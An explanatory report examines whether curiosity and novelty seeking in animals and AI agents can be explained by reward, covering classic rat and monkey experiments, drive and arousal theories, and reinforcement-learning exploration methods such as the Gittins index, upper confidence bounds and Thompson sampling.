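# Can curiosity and novelty seeking be explained by reward-based approach and avoidance?

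## What would it mean to explain curiosity by reward?

Curiosity is the motivation to obtain information, whether or not the information has any further use. It leads to exploration, as when rats walk into unfamiliar parts of a maze, monkeys take mechanical puzzles apart, or people read about places they will never visit. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists explain much other behaviour by reward. In these explanations, animals approach what benefits them, avoid what harms them, and learn from the results. Exploration is harder to explain this way because it often has no observable benefit and sometimes has drawbacks.

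*A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking* (Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which four monkeys sat in front of a screen and waited for juice. A pattern the monkey knew well appeared on the left or right, and if the monkey looked at it, another picture replaced it. Some patterns were always replaced by a picture the monkey had never seen, others by a familiar one. The juice came at the same moment and in the same amount whichever picture appeared, even if the monkey never looked at the pattern. All four monkeys moved their eyes sooner to the patterns that led to new pictures.

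The monkeys made no mistake, since looking did not reduce the juice they got. But their preference is puzzling, because an animal that works only for juice should not care which pattern it gets. An obvious reply is that new pictures are rewarding to monkeys. Depending on what the speaker means by "reward", that could be a discovery about monkeys or just another way of saying that they look at new pictures.

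### Five things called "reward"

In the plainest sense, a reward is a benefit such as food, water, money or points in a game. The experimenter chooses it before the session and can measure the amount. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) call the gains and penalties of an experiment "extrinsic rewards". This report uses the term "external reward", which covers the juice but not the new picture.

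Learning theorists also use "reward" for whatever strengthens the behaviour that came before it. If a pigeon pecks a key more often because pecking turns on a light, the light is a reward in this sense, even if it does the pigeon no good. Some philosophers use the word in a version of this sense. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2025) adopts Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, on which a thing is a reward because it triggers a particular kind of learning. Unlike a prize, such a reward need not follow any effort.

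Reward can also mean felt pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) describes how the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson split reward into wanting, liking and learning. Wanting is being drawn to something, liking is the pleasure it gives, and learning covers the associations and predictions that experience builds up. The core reactions of liking may be unconscious, so even this sense of reward doesn't always refer to a feeling, and a monkey can't report whether it feels pleasure.

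Neuroscientists also use the term "reward signal", usually for the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger important in learning and motivation. The term is a little loose, because many of these neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, reward is a number that an agent tries to maximize over time.

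Some definitions combine several of these. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) defines rewards as objects or events that generate approach, produce learning, represent good outcomes of decisions and engage positive emotions, and extends the word to money, beauty and mental events. This causes no problem when a thirsty monkey gets juice, because all these features occur together. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024) treats pleasure, learning and motivation as connected but separable, which matters for the new picture. The monkey approaches the picture and has learned how to get it, but it gains no juice, and we don't know whether it enjoys the picture. If a researcher counts approach alone as enough for "reward", the picture becomes a reward as soon as the monkey looks at it, so calling it a reward cannot explain why the monkey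 looked.

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent (an animal, a robot, a program) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each time step, the agent is in a state, s, which includes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, and it takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions in each state, and this rule may be partly random. At the next step, the agent enters a new state, s′, and receives a reward, r, which is a number that can be positive, zero or negative. Negative rewards represent harm.

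The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of all the rewards still to come, with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. A state can therefore give no reward now and still have a high value because it leads to reward later.

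At the start the agent doesn't know these values and has to estimate them. After every step it can compare what it had expected with what it now has, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state. The difference is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then shifts its estimate V(s) by some fraction of δ. Suppose a light comes on and the agent's estimate for the light is 0.5. A tone then replaces the light. The agent's estimate for the tone is 0.8, and no juice has come yet, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. If the agent corrects by half the error, the value of the light rises from 0.5 to 0.61 before any juice arrives. This is how something with no benefit of its own acquires value by predicting a benefit.

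In these terms, if the juice in the monkey's task is a reward of 1, nothing else is rewarded, and the juice comes one step after the picture, then every picture is worth 1 and every pattern is worth 0.9. An agent that has learned these values correctly has no reason to prefer either pattern. If each new picture also brings a reward of 0.2, the agent prefers the pattern that leads to new pictures, because that pattern is worth 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and the other is worth 0.9.

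Such an extra number is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or knowledge, such as the novelty of what it sees. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that many current models of curiosity have this form. The equations work as well with a reward of 0.2 for a new picture as with 1 for juice. They would work equally well with −0.2, but the agent would then prefer the old pictures. Reinforcement learning shows what an agent with a given reward will learn to do, but not what an animal's rewards are. Choosing a number to match a preference already observed explains very little about that preference.

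### Approach and avoidance describe behaviour

Approach is behaviour that brings an agent nearer to something, and avoidance is behaviour that keeps the agent away from it. A glance can count as approach. Both terms describe behaviour without specifying its cause, and in work on curiosity there are usually several possible causes.

One response to novelty is a reflex. Across species, new or surprising things draw the eyes and ears very quickly, and a fixed rule without learning can model this response. *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* (2016) reports that people also act faster after seeing a new image when no reward is on offer, and that the effect was strongest when they had little time to prepare. This effect could reflect a motive or just alertness.

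Another candidate is an association with juice that the animal learned earlier. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) describes monkeys that were free to look at cues to whether juice was coming, but got no reward for looking. They looked partly because the cues reduced their uncertainty, and partly because cues that predict juice become attractive in themselves, as the light did in the example above. Psychologists call this second effect conditioned reinforcement. Both causes produce the same kind of looking, so to separate them the experimenters had to vary how likely juice was before the cue appeared.

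Direct choices can be just as ambiguous. In *Ecological Origins of Object Salience* (2016), monkeys learned that some objects always brought a medium amount of juice, while others brought either a small or a large amount, with the same average. They chose the uncertain objects more than 79% of the time. They may have wanted to find out what they would get, or they may have liked the gamble. The study compares the result with earlier reports of risk-seeking in monkeys. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, raise the same difficulty about a monkey that works for a view of its surroundings, because it may think the view contains something it can use.

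Better evidence comes from actions that have no appeal of their own. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques two buttons that made a puppet appear. Neither button gave food, but they differed in how unpredictable the puppet's position was, and the monkeys tended to prefer moderate unpredictability. A reflex to look at puppets would not explain this preference, because the monkeys must have learned what the buttons do. The result suggests that something about the puppet's appearances strengthened the pressing, which makes it a reward in the learning theorist's sense, but more evidence is needed to identify what it was.

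Animals also often avoid new things, and this behavior needs to be interpreted with the same care. They may keep away because they expect harm, or out of a general caution that involves no prediction.

### Novelty, surprise and information gain

The "something" in such experiments could be at least three different things that everyday speech mixes up. Novelty is how rarely, or how long ago, the agent has met a thing. Surprise is how badly the agent predicted an observation. Information gain is how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs. Modirshanechi and colleagues separate novelty from surprise with two strings of letters. One repeats AAAB forever, and the other is random, with A three times as likely as B. B is rarer than A in both strings, so it is more novel. B is also more surprising than A in the random string, but in the repeating string neither letter is surprising once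 an observer knows the pattern.

The example can also show information gain if the watcher is unsure which string it is seeing. Suppose it has just seen AAA, thinks the two strings are equally likely, and knows that the repeating one would now produce a B. If a B comes, the probability of the repeating string rises from 50% to 80%. If an A comes, the watcher can rule out the repeating string. The table gives surprise as −log₂ of the probability that the watcher assigned to the letter, and information gain as the distance between its beliefs before and after seeing the letter (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), both in bits.

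| What the watcher knows | Next letter | Novelty | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string is random | B | higher | 2.00 | 0 |
| The string repeats, and B is due | B | higher | 0 | 0 |
| Could be either, after AAA | B | higher | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Could be either, after AAA | A | lower | 1.42 | 1.00 |

The most informative letter in the table is the common one. A B in a string known to be random is rare and surprising, but it doesn't change any belief about the string.

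Curiosity has no column because it is a property of the watcher. If each letter were hidden under a flap, curiosity would be whatever makes the watcher lift the flap when nothing depends on the letter. If the watcher stops once it has worked out which string it has, it was probably seeking information gain. If it continues for hours with a string it knows to be random, it can't be seeking information about the string, but it might be seeking surprise. The monkeys' task doesn't separate these explanations as clearly. The monkeys could tell from the pattern that a new picture was coming, so its novelty didn't surprise them, but they couldn't know what it would look like.

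Researchers don't agree on a definition of curiosity. Modirshanechi and colleagues see a growing consensus that curious behaviour serves no goal or task. Kidd and Hayden prefer to define curiosity as a drive for information, whatever the reason for it, because an observer often can't tell one reason from another. Their broader definition suits the present question better, because a definition that excludes further goals rules out in advance that curiosity is a means to external reward.

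### Three claims and what would count against them

On the instrumental account, agents explore because exploring raises later external reward. They should therefore explore more when it is more useful, and sometimes they do. Kidd and Hayden report that people explore more when they have more choices left in which to benefit from what they find. Evidence against the account would be exploration that persists after the agent has had every chance to learn that it changes nothing, or that continues even when it reduces external reward. The monkeys had long training with the patterns, and their preference stayed stable in recordings that ran from 26 sessions for one animal to 123 for another. It is hard to believe that they were still hoping for extra juice. A defender can answer that the monkeys brought the habit from outside the laboratory, where a new thing is sometimes food. Such a habit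 should weaken with training, but perhaps slowly.

A defender of the reward explanation can also argue that ancestors that inspected new things found more food, so monkeys inherit a taste for new things. That may well be right, but it explains how monkeys came to have the taste. On this account, the taste itself moves the monkey today, which is compatible with the rival view that the account was meant to defeat.

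That rival is the intrinsic-reward account, on which agents value novelty or information itself as a reward. To make the account testable, its defenders have to specify in advance what is rewarding (novelty, say, and how to count it) and then predict that it will affect behaviour as juice does. Animals should learn arbitrary actions that lead to it, and cues that predict it should become attractive, as the familiar patterns did. Animals should also be willing to trade it against other goods, and Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments in which the preference for information or novelty falls as the chance of punishment rises. It would count against the account if animals looked at novel things but could never learn to press a lever for them, or if the chosen measure failed to predict which things they explore. An animal's refusal to give up any juice for a new picture would be weaker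 evidence, because the picture might be worth very little to it. Recordings from dopamine neurons bear on the claim that novelty is a reward signal in the brain, but an animal could pass all the behavioural tests even if those neurons did not respond to novelty.

Redescription means calling whatever an agent seeks its reward, without measuring reward independently. If a monkey looks at new pictures, novelty is called the reward, and if it looks at old ones, familiarity is. No observation could count against this account, so it explains nothing. *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014) warns that "pleasure" can likewise become an empty label for reaching a goal.

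The intrinsic-reward account can easily become a redescription of the behavior it is meant to explain. This happens if the 0.2 in the worked example is inferred from the monkey's looking and then used to explain that looking. An experimenter could instead estimate the number from how much juice the monkey will give up for a new picture, then use it to make a falsifiable prediction about how the same monkey will choose in a task it has not yet met.

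## Which exploratory behaviours did early reward theories fail to explain?

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull published a theory that specified in advance what a reward is, so it did more than redescribe behaviour. On his drive-reduction theory, a bodily need, such as a lack of food, produces a drive, an uncomfortable internal state that pushes the animal to act. If the drive falls after an action, the animal becomes more likely to repeat that action. Hunger, thirst and sex are primary drives, which animals do not have to learn. Other things, such as money, motivate only through a learned link to a primary drive. In the reinforcement-learning equations above, Hull's rule makes r positive only when a bodily need falls.

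Hull also combined drive and learning by multiplication:

E = D × H

E is the tendency to make a response, D is the current drive, and H is the strength of the habit, which grows when the drive falls after the response. An animal with no unmet needs has a D close to zero, so it should do very little. A response that never lowers a drive should never become a habit.

Some of the experiments that contradict these predictions are older than Hull's book. In *Curiosity and Exploration*, Berlyne (1966) recalled that psychologists did only a few isolated studies of exploration before about 1950, and that the first demonstrations of its power then unsettled theories of motivation.

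### Rats that crossed an electric grid

Henry Nissen ran one of the isolated studies, published in 1930 and reprinted in full in Warden's *Animal Motivation* (1931). He tested whether rats would accept electric shocks for a chance to explore. He built a box with many short alleys beyond an electrified grid and furnished it with wood shavings, blocks, corks and a rubber mat. His 20 male rats always had food and water in their home cages, and he had kept them away from females for about 35 days, after which a male's sex drive is low. Each rat made five practice crossings and saw the inside of the box on the last two. In the 20-minute test, Nissen let the rat explore for 8 to 10 seconds after each crossing and then put it back at the start.

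For comparison he used rats from the same laboratory that had crossed the same grid to reach other things.

| What was beyond the grid | State of the rats | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Box to explore | Fed and watered | 6.0 |
| Water | Not thirsty | 3.7 |
| Small empty compartment | Sexually vigorous | 2.95 |
| Food | Not hungry | 2.7 |

Nissen wrote that the result suggested an exploratory drive but did not prove one. The rats varied a great deal, and one made 23 of the 120 crossings. The box was also about six times as large as the space in the other tests, so the rats may have wanted room to run. Nissen doubted this because their home cages gave them plenty of exercise.

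Later maze experiments answer that doubt better. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes how rats that have just explored one arm of a T-shaped maze tend to choose the other arm next. When both arms soon lead to the same place, the rats no longer show a strong preference. They were therefore choosing the less familiar place, which a wish for exercise would not explain.

Warden ranked the drives by crossings, and exploration came last. Mothers separated from newborn litters made 22.4 crossings, thirsty rats 20.4, hungry rats 18.2 and sexually motivated rats 13.8. But this ranking is hard to interpret because the hungry rats had gone three days without food, while Nissen, who tested exploration, had not deprived his rats of novelty. He considered shutting them in a small opaque box beforehand but decided against it because confinement might also have made them restless for exercise.

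Even six crossings are difficult to explain with Hull's theory, because the rats took repeated shocks without reducing any bodily need that the experimenters could identify.

### Learning a maze without food

Also in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats need a reward to learn. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 T-shaped junctions. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11. By day 12 the third group was doing as well as the group that always had food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning.

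If habits grow only when a drive falls, the rats should have learned almost nothing about the correct path during ten days without food in the maze. A follower of Hull could look for a small reward that the experimenters had missed, such as getting out of the maze. Ormrod (2008) points out that the rats without food also improved a little, which makes this explanation somewhat plausible.

Kenneth Spence, himself a drive-reduction theorist, ran a better-controlled test with Ronald Lippitt. Their rats were neither hungry nor thirsty when they explored a Y-shaped maze with food on the left and water on the right. After each run, the rats were put back in a cage with other rats, whichever side they had reached. Spence and Lippitt then made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial, most of the hungry rats went left and most of the thirsty rats went right. Returning to other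 rats could not have taught them where the food and water were, because it happened after runs to either side.

These experiments are stronger evidence against Hull's account of learning than against his account of motivation. A rat may remember where it saw food without having enjoyed learning the location. Tolman and Honzik's rats were also hungry, so hunger could have kept them moving.

### Monkeys that worked for a puzzle or a view

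In 1950, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that they had to work in the right order. The monkeys got no food for solving it and could see from the start that there was none inside. As Nagel reports, they kept working at the puzzle until they could solve it with high accuracy, and Harlow found that their learning curve looked like those of hungry or thirsty animals. On Hull's theory, the correct movements should not have become habits.

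In a discrimination task, an animal has to learn which of several cues goes with a reward. In *Discrimination learning by rhesus monkeys to visual-exploration motivation* (Butler, 1953), monkeys learned such a task when the reward was a view through a window. *Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys* (Moon, 1961) used visual exploration as the reward for pressing a bar. As with the macaques' puppet buttons, a reflex to look cannot explain such learning.

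Kidd and Hayden questioned such experiments because a monkey may expect to see something useful. A later experiment by Butler and Harlow makes food an unlikely explanation. Their monkeys learned tricks to open a door from a dimly lit room, and a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit, according to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*. A monkey looking for food should prefer the fruit, unless it has already eaten enough.

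### Could exploration be a learned route to food?

Hull's defenders can reply that all these animals could have learned to seek novelty from past experience, an argument Nissen had already sketched in 1930. Hunger makes a young animal move about, which brings it new sights and smells, and some of these lead to food. After many repetitions, novelty itself becomes attractive, just as the light in the earlier example gained value by predicting juice. A monkey would then work at a latch because new things had often come before meals.

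Nagel describes two answers the psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave to this reply. One is that animals play and explore too early in life to have learned the association. Willard Small, who studied the development of white rats in the 1890s, wrote that their curiosity outweighed their fear by the time they were three weeks old. Warden's laboratory did not wean its rats until about 30 days, so a three-week-old rat would still have been getting milk from its mother in a familiar nest. If meals had taught the rat to like any kind of place, that place would probably have been a familiar one.

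Berlyne also answered that exploration sometimes overrides hunger, thirst and danger. In 1925 John Dashiell kept rats without food for 24 hours and then returned them to their cages, where food was available. When he had changed the bedding, they explored it before eating. They had no need to find a route to food, because it was already in front of them. Perhaps they were checking for danger, in which case a drive theorist could count relief from fear as the reward. But fear doesn't explain Nissen's rats well, because they left a shock-free compartment and crossed an electrified grid to reach a strange box.

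In reading notes on George Loewenstein's review of curiosity research, Smus lists the objection that hunger and thirst easily disrupt curiosity. This weakens any claim that curiosity is a powerful drive, but Berlyne's argument requires only that animals sometimes explore when they could be eating.

Nagel also describes a more recent experiment in which Michael Kuba and colleagues gave octopuses shellfish and plastic toys. Hungry octopuses were more likely to explore the food by touch, but hunger did not affect how often they explored the toys. If they had explored the toys in the hope of finding food, they should have done so more often when hungry.

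### Adding a curiosity drive

According to *Stimulation Drives*, many psychologists preferred to keep the assumption that drives impel action and added a curiosity or exploratory drive to the list. On this view, a new object raises the drive, inspecting the object lowers it, and this reduction reinforces whatever the animal did. Harlow's monkeys would have learned to open the latches because opening them relieved their curiosity.

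It's easy to propose a drive after seeing the behaviour, so a curiosity drive needs a measure that is independent of exploration. Experimenters can measure hunger by the hours since the last meal. Warden's group did this and found that average crossings for food rose from 2.4 without deprivation to 18.2 after three days, then fell. Time in a monotonous cage might be a similar measure for curiosity, although Nissen had already seen how hard it would be to separate its effects from those of a lack of exercise.

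A further difficulty is that animals seek out the things that are supposed to raise the drive. Suppose a strange room raises a rat's curiosity by 3 and exploring it lowers curiosity by 3 one step later. If the rise counts as a negative reward, then with γ = 0.9 the return from entering is

−3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3

Staying out gives a reward of 0, so the rat should stay out. A theorist could count only falls in drive as rewarding and ignore rises. But then an animal could gain reward from any drive by raising it and then lowering it, and rats should delay meals to get more relief from hunger. Loewenstein (1994) made a similar criticism in *The psychology of curiosity*, that the theories of the 1960s did not explain why people voluntarily expose themselves to curiosity, for example by starting a crossword.

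### Seeking a middle level of arousal

The other repair was to drop the idea that animals always want less stimulation. In the 1950s, psychologists including Donald Hebb and Clarence Leuba proposed that the best level of arousal, which is roughly how alert and excited an animal is, lies somewhere in the middle. On this view, animals look for stimulation when they are below that level and try to get away from it when they are above.

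Suppose the best level is 5 and a bored monkey is at 2. A puzzle that adds 3 raises the monkey to 5, so it approaches. A sudden loud machine that adds 8 raises it to 10, so it retreats. A monkey already at 5 should leave the puzzle alone. This explains why an animal seeks out things that make it curious and, unlike a curiosity drive alone, also explains why some new things frighten it.

Berlyne's theory also used arousal, but he separated two kinds of exploration. In diversive exploration, a bored animal looks for stimulation from any source. In specific exploration, an animal investigates a particular thing that has made it curious. He also distinguished perceptual curiosity, which he thought people share with other animals, from epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge, which he attributed only to people.

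Specific exploration, the search for a particular piece of information, is harder for a theory of optimal arousal to explain. If an unsolved puzzle keeps a monkey's arousal at the level it prefers, solving the puzzle will lower its arousal again. The theory therefore predicts that the monkey will leave the last catch closed, and that a reader enjoying a detective story will stop before the final chapter. But people usually want the answer, and some will even accept electric shocks to get it.

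Berlyne replied that a moderate rise in arousal can be pleasant because a fall follows it, which may be true of detective stories. But if both the rise and the fall can be rewarding, the theory is consistent with an animal either opening the last catch or leaving it closed. To predict which it will do, a researcher would have to measure the animal's arousal independently of its behaviour and know its best level in advance.

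Loewenstein returned to the comparison with hunger, describing curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. This explains why people want the answer, which closes the gap, but on its own it doesn't explain why they look for gaps. For that, the answer has to be worth more than the discomfort it removes. If it is worth 5 in the example of the strange room, the return becomes −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, and the rat should go in. This extra value is placed on the information itself rather than on reducing a drive.

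### Reward without a bodily need

Hull's critics therefore had a good case against defining reward as the reduction of a bodily need, but not against learning theorists' broader definition, anything that strengthens behaviour. Harlow's puzzle and Butler's window both met the broader definition, and so does novelty in later experiments with rats. The review *Novelty Seeking and Reward* reports that rats come to prefer a place where they have repeatedly met new things. Food can make a place attractive in the same way.

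The early experiments do not show what the reward was. A new alley, a moving latch and a changing view all offer novelty, surprise and information, and the latch also gives the monkey something to control. Nissen, Harlow and Butler did not vary these separately, so an intrinsic-reward account could fit their results with any of several rewards in place of food.

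## Is exploration only a means to later reward?

Harlow's monkeys got no food for opening latches, but an unrewarded action can still make sense if it brings an agent more food later. On the instrumental account, all exploration is a means to later reward. How much exploration this account can justify depends largely on how many chances the agent will have to use what it learns.

### When an unknown option is worth trying

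Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. The agent has never pulled the second, but knows that it either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability.

With only one pull, the agent should take the known lever, because the unknown one is worth 0.5 on average. With two pulls, it can try the unknown lever first. Half the time it gets 1 and pulls again for another 1. The other half it gets 0 and goes back to the known lever for 0.6. The average total is

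0.5 × (1 + 1) + 0.5 × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3

Two pulls of the known lever give only 1.2. With ten pulls, trying the unknown lever first gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (9 × 0.6) = 7.7, while staying with the known lever gives 6.0.

This agent explores even though it gets no reward for novelty or learning. On its first pull it loses 0.1 on average, because it can expect 0.5 instead of 0.6. After that it knows which kind of lever it has, so it can expect 0.8 per pull (1 half the time, 0.6 the other half) instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.2 on each remaining pull. With n pulls, the total expected gain from exploring is 0.2(n − 1) − 0.1.

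That 0.2 is the value of information, which is how much knowing something raises the agent's expected reward. It depends on what the agent would do differently with the information. If the known lever gave a reward of 1, learning about the other lever would have no value, because the agent would have no reason to switch. Information that arrives after the last pull also has no value, because it can't change any choice.

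Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for the value of learning what an option is really worth. Learning this brings a gain only if the option that looked best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or another option turns out to be better than the one that looked best. The agent multiplies each possible gain by its probability and adds the results. For the unknown lever, the gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with probability 0.5, which again gives 0.2. The formula assumes that the agent learns the exact value, so it can overstate what a single try is worth when a lever's rewards vary.

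### Comparing an uncertain option with a sure one

Working through every sequence of pulls becomes tedious with more than a few levers. The mathematician John Gittins found a way to score each lever separately. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes his idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one. The unknown lever's Gittins index, g, is the amount a known lever would have to pay per pull to be exactly as good.

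Take an agent that can continue pulling forever, with discount factor γ. A known lever that pays g is worth g/(1 − γ) in total. Trying the unknown lever is worth 1/(1 − γ) half the time. The other half, the agent gets nothing now and then falls back on the known lever, which is worth γg/(1 − γ). Setting the two plans equal gives

g = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5γ)

If γ = 0, the agent ignores the future and g is 0.5, the lever's average payment. If γ = 0.9, g is about 0.91, so the agent should give up a sure 0.9 per pull to try a lever that may pay nothing. The whole difference between 0.5 and 0.91 comes from later payments, though someone watching might think the agent liked unfamiliar levers.

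Scully and Terenin's example is a search problem that economists call Pandora's box. An agent has one open box containing a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. Box A contains 14 or 0, with equal chances. Box B contains 18 with a probability of one fifth, and otherwise 0. The agent can keep only one prize. If it could open just one more box, it should choose A, which gives an average of 11 after the fee, against 10.6 for B. But it can also open the other box if the first contains 0, and then starting with B gives an average of 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A. The index gives this order directly. A is worth opening only if the best prize so far is below 12, and B only if it is below 13, so B has the higher index and should be opened first.

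Scully and Terenin prove that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal if the options are independent and each changes only when the agent chooses it. The proof often doesn't apply to real foraging, which can break these conditions. For example, a monkey that finds ripe figs in one tree also learns something about the next tree, so the trees aren't independent options.

### Planning over beliefs

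A more general method includes the agent's beliefs in its state. In the lever problem, the agent can be unsure what the second lever pays, know that it pays 1, or know that it pays 0. Pulling that lever moves the agent from the first of these states to one of the other two. The usual reinforcement-learning equations can then assign a value to each state, and the agent picks the action with the highest value without separately deciding whether to explore.

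Computer scientists call this a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. Amin and colleagues point out that in such a problem, a reduction in uncertainty is "not valued just for its own sake". It is valued because the agent may use it to get reward, which makes this a purely instrumental account of exploration.

The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. If a lever gives a reward only some of the time, the agent's belief has to reflect how often it has and has not done so, and these counts can grow without limit. In the survey's example with two places and two actions, the number of combinations of place and belief quadruples with every step, reaching about a million after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. A rat in a maze seems unlikely to work through them all, so a plausible instrumental account of animal exploration has to allow for shortcuts.

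### Confidence bonuses and Thompson sampling

One common shortcut adds a bonus to options that the agent has tried less often. In a typical version, called an upper confidence bound, each option gets the score

average reward so far + √(ln n / N)

where n is the number of choices the agent has made in total and N is the number of times it has chosen this option. Suppose it has pulled lever A 90 times for an average of 0.6 and lever B 10 times for an average of 0.5. The scores are 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83 for A and 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18 for B, so the agent pulls B. If B continues to average 0.5, the scores become equal after about 35 more pulls and the agent goes back to A. The bonus allows for the possibility that B is better than it has seemed so far.

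In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the agent picks one possibility at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts as if that possibility were true. It uses no bonus and never calculates what information is worth. In the lever problem, half the time it supposes that the unknown lever pays 1 and pulls it. Otherwise it pulls the known lever and picks again next time. This delays finding out what the unknown lever pays by about one pull on average, and over ten pulls the agent earns about 7.5, close to the 7.7 of the best plan.

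These shortcuts lead to mistakes that an exact planner would avoid. With one pull left, the planner takes the sure 0.6, but the Thompson sampler still tries the unknown lever half the time. An agent with a bonus also tries it if the bonus is larger than 0.1. Exploring on a last choice therefore doesn't refute every version of the instrumental account. But its defenders have to specify the shortcut in advance, because otherwise they could explain any useless exploration as a mistake caused by some shortcut.

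### Learning to explore from reward alone

An agent could also learn to explore without these formulas. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to estimate the value of each action from a record of its recent actions and rewards, and to take the action with the highest estimate. They gave it no bonus for exploring. In one task, the model chose among three levers that gave rewards with different probabilities. In the other, it had to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into holes, and it received a larger reward for arriving sooner. Each set of levers or grid lasted for a random number of episodes, or attempts, before a new one replaced it.

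The experimenters varied how often a task recurred and how much of the past the model's input included, measured in tokens, the units that make up that input. Random play scores 0, and an agent that already knows the best choices scores 1.

| Average episodes per task | Memory in tokens | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
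| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | – |

With 30 episodes per task and the longest memory, the model did better on the levers than Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614. It did no better than chance when tasks rarely recurred or when its memory was too short. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration can emerge from reward alone if tasks recur and the agent remembers enough.

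Their evidence for the memory condition is weaker than it appears, because they measured exploration mainly by the reward it brought. A model that forgets what it finds would score badly even if it explored all the time. The low scores show that exploring no longer led to reward, but the model may still have explored.

They had also expected exploration to require a third condition, that training give weight to rewards in later episodes. When they set this weight to zero, training no longer rewarded the model for learning something useful for the next episode. Its score on the levers stayed about the same. On the grid it fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still far better than random play. If this was exploration, even training did not favor it as a means to later reward.

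The proposed explanation is an accidental form of Thompson sampling. The model's estimates shift with irrelevant details of the record it is given, so picking the highest estimate is a bit like acting on a random draw from a range of plausible estimates. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this. Before each test, they filled the model's memory with records of random play. They then measured how varied its choices were by comparing runs that started from different records, so some of the variety could have come from the records themselves.

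The training data came entirely from random actions too, so the model never had to collect the experience that taught it to explore. This is a serious limitation, because agents that collect their own data can learn not to explore. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, studied a set of levers in which the first always gave a better reward than average, but not the best. A new agent hasn't yet learned to use what it finds, so it may discover a better lever and not pull it again. At this stage, exploring only lowers its reward. Training therefore teaches it to stay with the first lever, and it never gets the practice that would have made exploring worthwhile.

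An agent trained in the standard way on total reward earned 56.1 in this task. Thompson sampling earned 123.3 and an upper confidence bound earned 116.8. Norman and Clune solved the problem by training two policies, one to explore and one to exploit. They gave the exploring policy credit only when the exploiting policy did better afterwards, and the combination earned 127.7. Exploration was still a means to external reward, but the experimenters had to keep the reward lost while exploring from counting against it. Rewarding novelty was less successful in a different task, where a method with a temporary bonus for visiting new states scored −0.2, against 2.0 for the two policies.

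Training can also make an agent do worse at first and better later. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave language models up to three attempts at a task and counted success on later attempts, discounted, toward the return from earlier ones. In the game Minesweeper, their model succeeded on the first attempt 44.1% of the time, against 52.0% for the best model trained on single attempts. Within three attempts, the figures were 74.4% and 55.1%. The pattern was the same in a simulated shopping task. The instrumental account predicts this trade-off, and the model tried a wider range of actions than the other models did. But Jiang and colleagues also trained it to write notes on its failures, so part of the improvement may come from better use of the first attempt rather than from more exploration.

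### Can a mind do without curiosity?

In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that an agent may not need to be curious if it can work out when information is useful. He distinguishes three things that people call curiosity: something we care about for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave us because it led to useful behaviour, and the useful behaviour itself. He argues that an AI will probably need the behaviour, since it has to notice when it is surprised or confused and look for explanations, but this doesn't mean it will care about learning for its own sake.

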